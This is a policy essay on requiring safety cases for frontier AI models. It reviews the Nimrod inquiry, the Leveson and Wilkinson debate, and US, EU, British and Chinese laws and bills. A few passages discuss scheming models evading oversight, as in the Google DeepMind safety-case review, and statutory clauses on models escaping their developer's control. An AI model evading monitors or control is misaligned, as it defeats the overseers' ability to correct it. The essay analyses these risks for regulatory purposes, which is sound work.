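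Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the Nimrod Review, which reported in 2009. *normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books) records his finding that the safety case took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". He thought the work had been undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the manufacturers wrote the safety case without involving the engineers and crews at the aircraft's base. It did not properly address 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

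An AI developer could easily assume that a family of models is safe because millions of people have used it without a disaster. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who answered similar reasoning about the space shuttle *Challenger* by pointing out that earlier flights had survived a known fault, but this did not guarantee that the next one would.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the problem lies in the safety case method itself. She argues in *Cost-Effective Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that "there is always a way to argue that something is safe", even when it isn't. People who set out to prove that a system is safe concentrate on the evidence that supports this, which psychologists call confirmation bias. She concludes that regulators should not certify a system based on an argument that it is safe.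 *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

Leveson also states that the Nimrod investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. Haddon-Cave's own account is milder, listing the safety case as one of seven steps towards the loss, along with poor design, earlier leaks, ageing and budget cuts. He still calls safety cases "invaluable". He recommends renaming them "Risk Cases", keeping them short, and having the people who fly and maintain the aircraft help write them.

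Peter Wilkinson, who worked on the offshore regime at HSE from 1991 to 2001, gives a fuller defence in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He argues that a demanding regulator is the usual protection against confirmation bias, and that Leveson gave this too little attention. He also disputes a claim in Leveson (2011), *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, that some industries with safety cases have had much higher accident rates. He says that Leveson gave no source and that North Sea figures don't support the claim. But the figures he cites begin in the late 1990s, several years after the regime started, so they can't show whether it reduced accidents. Wilkinson and Leveson agree that rigorous studies are scarce.

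The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case gives more direct evidence about AI. One premise of the safety case was that a scheming model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to do severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers found a counterexample in the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update from a security company crashed 8.5 million computers. The outage required no stealth, only access to an important system and a failure of the usual checks. Their other main example, a 2012 trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, is weaker because the loss was below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm.

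The reviewers also found that the safety case never defined "severe harm" or explained what "internal deployment" covered. If internal deployment included all of Google, about 185,000 employees might use the model. Critics can fairly cite these serious gaps, but the reviewers could find them because Google DeepMind had written out its premises. A table of test scores would have contained no claim about stealth for them to refute. This supports the fifth premise, provided that somebody outside the company checks the argument for mistakes.

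A law can build the search for counter-evidence into the safety case process. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has a checklist for cyber inability arguments that covers whether the developer has looked for evidence against its own claim and whether any step assumes the conclusion. The regulator could also pay a second team to write the best argument that the release is dangerous, and read it alongside the developer's safety case.

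Another criticism concerns what the safety case covers. Leveson argues that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself, because safety depends on the system around it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) applies this to AI models, which other companies build into their own products. It recommends that developers supply a "component" safety case stating what the model can be relied on to do, so that customers can use it in their own safety arguments. For misuse, a developer could at least specify which safeguards still work when another company runs the product and which safeguards that company must provide.

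### Claims that AI science can't yet support

Wasil and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that a developer should have to keep the risk of a major biological or cyber disaster below 1 in 100,000. They don't say whether this means each year or over the model's lifetime. They compare this to the American rule that a reactor design must have an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years. Reactor engineers can calculate such a figure from the failure rates of pumps and valves, but AI developers have no comparable records.

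Testing alone can't supply the missing figure. If a safeguard never fails in n independent attempts, an analyst can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take 300,000 attempts without a failure, and even that result would apply only to attempts like those in the test. Bengio and colleagues themselves say that evaluations sometimes reveal a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out.

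IDAIS asks for a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. If that standard is read strictly, probably no model above the threshold could meet it today, so the duty to make a safety case would become a ban. Supporters of a ban may welcome this, but a legislature should decide openly whether to impose one.

Britain's "reasonably practicable" test offers a more workable standard. A developer would estimate the risk as a range, identify the assumptions that matter most, and show that any further safeguard would cost far more than the reduction in risk would justify. Developers can already do this. But the regulator might accept a model whose true risk nobody knows. It could limit the harm by allowing release to vetted users first, and to others only as the evidence improved.

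### A reward for not finding the capability

A capability trigger gives developers a reason to test badly. Suppose a safety case and the delay it causes would cost a developer $50 million, and that a careful test would have an 80% chance of finding the dangerous capability, while a careless one would have a 30% chance. The careless test would save the developer $25 million on average, and it would also be cheaper to run.

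A fine can remove this advantage if outsiders have a reasonable chance of discovering what the developer missed:

Minimum fine = cost of the safety case ÷ chance that outsiders discover the missed capability

The fine has to exceed $100 million if the chance of detection is one in two, and $1 billion if it is one in twenty. A court may be unwilling to impose a fine as large as $1 billion. Independent testing and protection for employees who report weak tests are therefore more useful than a severe penalty.

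Two rules discussed earlier would also help. Under a cannot-rule-out rule, a developer would no longer save money by running a vague test. Requiring a short safety case from every frontier developer would make a developer explain a careless test. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied stronger safeguards in 2025 before they had proof of danger, so developers don't always follow the incentive. But they were following thresholds they had written themselves, and a legal duty that cost more would strengthen the incentive.

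### Costs for new companies

Requiring safety cases may also protect the largest companies from competition. A $10 million safety case would add 1% to the cost of a model that took $1 billion to train, but would triple the cost for a startup that spent $5 million adapting an open-weight model. Khan compares such requirements to a tollbooth at the entrance to the frontier, and says their effect depends on where the threshold is set and who pays.

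Exempting small companies would be a mistake, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its developer is small. A government could instead pay for the independent tests. When a small company adapts another developer's model, the original developer could share the parts of its safety case that still apply.

Large companies may also gain influence over the rules. Khan warns that an agency free to update its own standards can be influenced by whichever company knows most about the technology. She recommends public consultation on each change, which slows the agency but lets smaller companies and critics object.

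### Other instruments for the same harms

Even if regulation is justified, the safety case may not be the best instrument. The table compares it with five other instruments for three versions of the danger.

| Instrument | A novice seeks a biological weapon with a hosted model | Criminals use a hosted model for ransomware | An attacker uses a foreign open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case | The developer must justify its safeguards before release | The same, with a response time of hours | Little effect |
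| Transparency duties | Outsiders may spot weak safeguards, perhaps after release | Incident reports help to improve the rules | Little effect |
| Liability with insurance | Weak, because the damage may exceed what the company can pay | Stronger, because losses are frequent and insurable | Courts may be unable to reach the developer |
| Licensing | The government can refuse the release | The same, but frequent updates strain the process | Can stop sales but not downloads |
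| Fixed safeguards | Guarantee a minimum, such as filters and identity checks | The same, but attackers adapt quickly | Little effect |
| Controls on materials | Work whichever model the novice used | No effect | Work for biology but not for cyberattacks |

**Transparency duties** are the easiest to introduce. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends California's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims. The approach is meant for situations where acting early may entrench bad rules and waiting may leave society exposed. But Khan points out that under a disclosure rule like the one OpenAI proposed, the company would both write the report and decide what to leave out as a trade secret. She recommends giving a regulator the full report in confidence, which would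 also suit a safety case.

Licensing can build on a safety case by giving the government power to reject it. Without some such power, a developer could submit a poor safety case and release the model anyway. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual path in which developers first submit a risk assessment before large training runs and later, perhaps, need a regulator's approval. Anthropic has itself drafted a bill that would let the government block a dangerous launch, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026).

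Fixed safeguards avoid part of the problem that Leveson identified. Leveson (2014, *NYTimes*) argued in a post to an engineering mailing list that a company following a required process can't select favourable evidence. But somebody still has to choose the process, and may choose badly. Wilkinson suggests that fixed rules suit American nuclear submarines because one organisation runs a few similar types, whereas oil platforms differ too much. Frontier AI resembles the submarines in having few developers, but its technology changes much faster. Some rules would probably last, such as keeping logs and requiring two people to approve access to model weights, but a rule specifying a particular filter might be out of date within months. Cullen recommended combining fixed rules with more flexible regulation for offshore platforms, and the same mixture would suit AI.

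**Controls on materials** protect against attackers regardless of which model they use. In DNA-synthesis screening, companies that make DNA to order check each order and the customer's identity. Governments already restrict nuclear materials and some chemicals for similar reasons. These controls also reduce uplift. If screening halved both figures in the earlier example, where a model raised a group's chance of success from 1% to 3%, the uplift would fall from two percentage points to one, leaving less risk for the safety case to address. For biological risk from foreign open-weight models, spending on screening will do more than spending on domestic safety cases. Screening does not protect against cyberattacks, where the closest equivalent is faster software repair.

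### Disagreements about facts and about uncertainty

Better evidence could settle several of these disputes. Researchers don't yet know whether safety cases reduce accidents, how often reviewers find errors that change a decision, how many customers a strict law would drive abroad, or how much compliance would cost new companies. A government could learn some of this by requiring safety cases for a few years, publishing the reviewers' main findings, and comparing each developer's predictions with what happened.

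Some other disagreements would remain even if everybody accepted the same facts. Suppose two officials agree that a model's yearly risk of causing a mass-casualty event is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and that a risk of up to 1 in 10,000 is tolerable. One would allow the release because nobody has shown that the risk is too high, while the other would forbid it because nobody has shown that the risk is low enough. They disagree about who should bear the uncertainty. Bystanders may die if the release is wrongly allowed, whereas the developer loses revenue and its customers lose a useful product if it is wrongly forbidden.

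When it is uncertain whether a model could help someone build biological weapons, the developer should bear the burden of that uncertainty, because it can pay for more tests and better safeguards and the public can't. A delay is also temporary, unlike the deaths an epidemic would cause. The choice is closer for cyber capability because defenders need the model too. Giving them access first shares the burden more fairly than either a ban or a general release.

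A lower threshold makes the developer, rather than the public, bear more of the uncertainty, so choosing the threshold would be partly a political decision even with better tests.

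## What laws and bills require

Legislators have so far set their thresholds mostly by computing power and revenue, not by what a model can do. No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a full safety case, meaning an argument about a particular model that someone outside the company must accept before release. The American state laws require a framework for the whole company and a report on each model. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must also justify in writing why they consider a model's risks acceptable.

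| | EU AI Act with its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or designation by the European Commission | More than 10²⁶ operations and, for the main duties, yearly revenue above $500 million | The same two tests |
| Who decides that it is met | The developer, then the Commission's AI Office | The developer, unless the attorney general sues | The developer, unless the attorney general sues |
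| What document the developer owes | A framework, and a Model Report that justifies the remaining risk | A published framework, and a transparency report on each new model | Much the same as in California |
| Who reviews it | The AI Office and, in most cases, outside evaluators | Nobody has to before release | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| What happens if it fails | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also have a model withdrawn | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

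California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a similar law, SB 315. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington research centre CSIS, reports that the Illinois law requires outside evaluation. Legislators in California and New York included the same requirement in earlier versions of their bills but removed it from the final versions. California only requires developers to disclose whether they used outside evaluators.

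### The European Model Report

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date the Commission could start enforcing them. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. For the most powerful models, the Act lists only four broad duties: evaluation, assessing and reducing risk, reporting serious incidents, and cybersecurity. The Code supplies the detail. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

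A Model Report contains most of the parts of a safety case. The developer describes the model and its tests, explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, gives the safety margin, and states what conditions would invalidate that reasoning. For the oil platform described at the start, such a condition would be a crew of more than 200. The report must cover the four named risks, which include CBRN and cyber offence.

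Unlike under the older regimes, the developer itself chooses how much risk is acceptable and may release the model before the AI Office accepts the report. An offshore operator can't start production on those terms. The developer also doesn't need outside evaluators if the model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find suitable experts. The first exception is reasonable for a small update, but only if the earlier model was properly evaluated.

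### Compute as the trigger

The compute threshold in the state laws comes from SB 1047, a bill that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing to train, and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, which is an argument for a capability trigger. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold and added the revenue test.

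The thresholds determine which models the law covers. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI listed three models above 10²⁶ operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Claude Mythos Preview, which had caused more alarm than any of the three, was not among them. Developers rarely publish their training compute, so the list probably leaves out some models that pass the threshold. This is a weakness of compute thresholds, because outsiders can't easily check which models the law covers.

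An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act also covered cheaper models trained on a stronger model's outputs, if the computing cost at least $5 million, but the final text dropped them. An open-weight model as good at hacking as Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore falls under the main duties only if it exceeds the compute threshold and its developer meets the revenue test, regardless of its score on the hacking test.

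The EU AI Act comes closest to a capability trigger. It lets the Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and consider the model's capabilities in doing so. A legislature could turn this power into a true capability trigger by requiring the regulator to designate any model that passes a stated capability test.

SB 53 also addresses capability through thresholds that developers set themselves. A large developer must define thresholds for catastrophic risk, publish them and keep to them, and breaking its own rule violates the law. Disputes such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex can therefore have legal consequences. The requirement also gives companies a reason to promise less or to word their promises loosely.

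### The statutory wording on weapons and cyberattacks

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also do one of the following:

- give "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
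- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York and Illinois use the same figure of 50 people. Earlier bills had set it at 100.

The weapons clause covers chemical and biological weapons, as well as the nuclear and radiological ones that Anthropic and OpenAI have removed from their main thresholds. It doesn't specify a baseline, although the law excludes information that is already public in a substantially similar form. It also doesn't specify whether the person receiving help is a novice or an expert, so the developer has to decide.

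The cyber clause is much narrower. It applies when the model attacks more or less alone, so, like the Beijing red line, it could miss a model that only assists a human hacker. The harm must also come from a single incident, which excludes even more cases. In the invented ransomware example, AI nearly tripled yearly losses, but each attack cost only $450,000, so no number of them would add up to a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Most of the AI-assisted attacks that the NCSC described in autumn 2026 would also not count, unless one did exceptional damage.

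The Code has no minimum number of deaths for its named risks, and its definition of cyber offence includes helping human attackers. Its threshold for reporting is also lower, since one person's death can be a serious incident. Reports are due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for several other harms. California and Illinois usually allow fifteen days, and New York allows 72 hours. All three shorten this to 24 hours when there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

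### Whether the fines are large enough

In the earlier example, a fine had to exceed $100 million to make careless testing unprofitable, assuming outsiders had an even chance of detecting it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is a hundredth of that. Under the AI Act, a company with $10 billion in yearly turnover could face a fine of $300 million.

This comparison is a little unfair to California's law, because a framework and a report cost far less than a full safety case, and a public lawsuit would hurt a developer in other ways. But if a state added a safety case requirement to SB 53 without changing the penalties, a company could treat the fine as a minor expense.

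### How OpenAI answers the two sets of law

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both California's law and the EU Code. The document serves as the company's published framework in California and as the public summary of a longer framework in Europe. The transparency report for California and the Model Report for Europe are also the same document. OpenAI OpCo, an American company, is responsible for complying with California's law, and an Irish company is responsible for complying with the EU Code.

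| What the law or Code requires | What OpenAI provides |
|---|---|
| Thresholds for serious risk | Three tiers each for cyber offence and CBRN; Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the High and Critical levels of its Preparedness Framework |
| A reason for accepting the remaining risk | A written justification, with foreseeable conditions under which it may no longer hold |
| A decision rule | No deployment while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
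| Updates | A decision every six months on whether to revise the report on its most capable models, and a yearly review of the framework |
| Openness about changes | A published log of material changes, within 30 days |

The written justification is the part closest to a safety case, but OpenAI doesn't promise to publish it and doesn't state what level of risk is acceptable. It says it "may" seek outside experts' views, which is weaker than a duty to obtain their agreement.

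The framework is also narrower than the statute in two places. First, OpenAI refers to more than 50 fatalities, while SB 53 also counts serious injuries. An attack like the one on the Tokyo subway, which injured far more people than it killed, would therefore probably meet California's figure but not OpenAI's. OpenAI gives its figure as one example of severe harm, however, so it could still count such an attack. Second, OpenAI defines CBRN risk to include nuclear and radiological attacks, but its upper two tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. For nuclear and radiological threats, it promises further research and talks with national security officials.

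The tiers also have no specific consequences. OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level appears in its Preparedness Framework, which covers practices beyond its legal obligations. A Californian prosecutor could probably enforce the *Frontier Governance Framework* more easily, but it says only that safeguards should suit the model's capability.

### Britain and China

Britain requires safety cases for oil platforms and nuclear plants but has no equivalent law for AI. In 2024 the government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it had introduced no bill by the end of 2025. AISI tests models by agreement with the companies. No capability finding legally obliges a developer to submit a safety case or any other document, and a company that refuses testing faces no penalty.

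China comes closer to requiring approval before release, though for different reasons. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration before it can lawfully launch a generative AI service that is offered to the Chinese public and could influence public opinion. The assessment deals largely with the content of the model's answers. The government-backed *AI Safety Governance Framework*, revised in September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, but it is guidance without penalties.

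The Chinese rules also concern services for people in mainland China. They give little protection to people elsewhere when a Chinese company publishes a model's weights.

### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would require large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risk and hire "independent verification organizations", private auditors licensed by the government. The auditors would check twice a year whether the developer was obeying the law and whether its framework was adequate, according to the news site ArcaMax. Violating the safety requirements could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

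On 23 July the two representatives introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Restrepo (2026) reports in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it would apply above 10²⁶ operations, a figure that officials could change by rule. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. The two bills differ greatly on the five questions.

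| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Compute and the size of the company | Compute and the size of the company, in the policy framework behind the draft |
| Who decides that it is met | Licensed auditors, under rules from a new under secretary of commerce | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| What document the developer owes | A published framework, plus incident reports | An outside evaluation of its models and practices |
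| Who reviews it | The auditors, for the very largest developers | The evaluators, who must report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| What happens if it fails | The commerce secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | The department must persuade a federal court to block the model |

The FRONTIER Act would require outside auditors to judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, which the state laws mostly don't do. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, says the auditors would assess whether the company's framework would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it properly. They would still be judging the company's procedures, and good procedures don't guarantee that a particular model is safe.

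The bill could still lead to safety cases without further legislation. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists three sets of rules that the under secretary would have to make, each with a 180-day deadline. One set would establish minimum requirements for frameworks, and the under secretary might use it to require a safety case whenever a model crossed a CBRN or cyber threshold. But a developer could argue in court that Congress had not authorised such a requirement.

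The House referred the bill to two committees. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

### Anthropic's draft and the reaction to it

Anthropic had called for strong government powers before the leak. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the release of models that fail high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the company's policy framework from the same month proposed a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, lower than California's, and fines linked to global revenue.

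The leaked text would make that power hard to use. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk must be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. This list is shorter than California's because it omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

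*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the judge would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that the judge would not be required to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

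The word "imminent" matters as much as the numbers. Suppose tests suggest that a model adds a 1 in 100 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but a judge could reasonably find that such an attack isn't imminent, and the model would stay on sale. Under a safety case regime, the developer would have to show that the chance was acceptably low. The FRONTIER Act's emergency power also depends on an imminent risk, so it too would suit a crisis better than a steady danger, which the Act's auditors would have to deal with.

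Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Hashim did say that the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research were better than the FRONTIER Act's.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the draft bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He described the text as a translation of the company's published ideas that left out some of what the company wanted (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026). On 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that he had not read it, and that his team had gone beyond its intended task (EconoTimes, *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative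 Text*, 2026). This explanation may be accurate, but the draft shows how a general promise to let governments block dangerous models can weaken when someone writes down the conditions.

### Amodei's five principles and a stricter bill

A week earlier, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, had set out five elements for a federal law:

1. requirements to assess risk
2. testing and auditing
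3. evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's
4. speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance
5. pacing the frontier, including government power to block risky training

For the fourth, he suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted an experimental 14-day wait. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

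The first three principles would supply an assessment, test evidence, and outsiders who can see what the developer leaves out, which together are much of what a safety case needs. Embedded evaluators are especially useful for spotting omissions, because an outside reviewer who sees only the finished document may not know which tests went badly. But the list does not require the developer to combine the evidence into an argument that someone else must accept. The fifth principle covers danger during training, which neither the state laws nor a trigger tied to release handles well.

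The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter controls, published Hamza Chaudhry's *AI Threat Prevention Act* (2026) on 4 December. The proposal would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys systems that could enable cyberattacks, help to build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Of the federal proposals, it comes closest to making these dangers the trigger for a duty before release. Its main document would be a tester's findings rather than a developer's argument. This avoids some of the confirmation bias that worried Leveson, but leaves the testers to find the problems. A ban would need a much more exact threshold than a safety case does, since a developer couldn't answer a doubtful finding with evidence about its safeguards.

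### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company was shaping the rules to suit itself, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The state laws apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the federal proposals also exempt small firms from most requirements, so the usual complaint that small rivals can't afford to comply is weak against these laws and bills.

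A more plausible danger is that AI companies will influence lawmakers to pass weak rules. CSIS finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did, while stricter bills failed. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal law, according to ARI. Anthropic's draft would have let the companies pay evaluators who had certified themselves. Licensing the auditors, or having a public body choose them, would address this danger better than having no law.

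### Federal override of state law

The Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that labour unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected. According to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would override state rules on risk transparency, auditing and incident reports for frontier models but leave consumer and child protection to the states. Anthropic's draft went further, with language meant to stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

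With a single national standard, the few people able to write and review safety documents wouldn't have to handle fifty sets for a model that is released everywhere. But overriding state laws would also stop states from trying out stronger rules, such as the compulsory evaluations in Illinois. That loss is greatest if only Congress can strengthen the federal law. This would have been true of Anthropic's draft, which gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model. The FRONTIER Act at least lets officials revise its rules. Amodei now says that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", which would let a state require a safety case even if Congress did not.

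### The First Amendment

Americans who oppose requiring approval before release can also appeal to the Constitution. Courts are very suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that forbid speech until an official permits it. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was protected expression and that the government's licensing scheme for exporting it was unlawful, though the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A developer could make a similar claim about model weights.

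The claim is stronger for open-weight releases, which resemble publication, than for hosted services. Even for open weights, the government could reply that hardly anyone reads them to learn an idea, and that it is regulating what the software does. No American court appears to have settled the question.

If courts treated a release as speech, the burden of proof might have to change. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove that the film was unprotected. Anthropic's draft follows that pattern, whereas a safety case regime puts the burden on the developer.

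The duty to write a safety case could also face a legal challenge. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online businesses report on how their services might expose children to harmful content, partly because it forced companies to give opinions on a disputed subject. A safety case also contains opinions about risk. Legislators could make a successful challenge less likely by limiting the duty to what a model enables people to do, such as breaking into computers or producing a weapon, and by asking for test results and technical reasons instead of views on social harm.

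### The Trump administration

President Trump told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). A December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. After the release of Mythos Preview, the White House considered requiring a review of models before release, but its June 2026 order only invited companies to give the government early access.

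The administration has still intervened, using export controls on 12 June to block people who are not US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) concluded that the government could now stop a model from spreading but had not settled who should decide or what evidence should count. By August, ARI was reporting that officials regularly delayed releases based on criteria they had not specified.

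ARI campaigns for regulation, so it has an interest in making present practice look arbitrary. If its account is right, though, opposition to regulation has not left developers free to release what they like, because the government can block a release without saying what would change its decision. A safety case with a published trigger would mean more work for developers, but they would know in advance what they had to show, and a court or Congress could later check whether officials had applied the same standard to every company.
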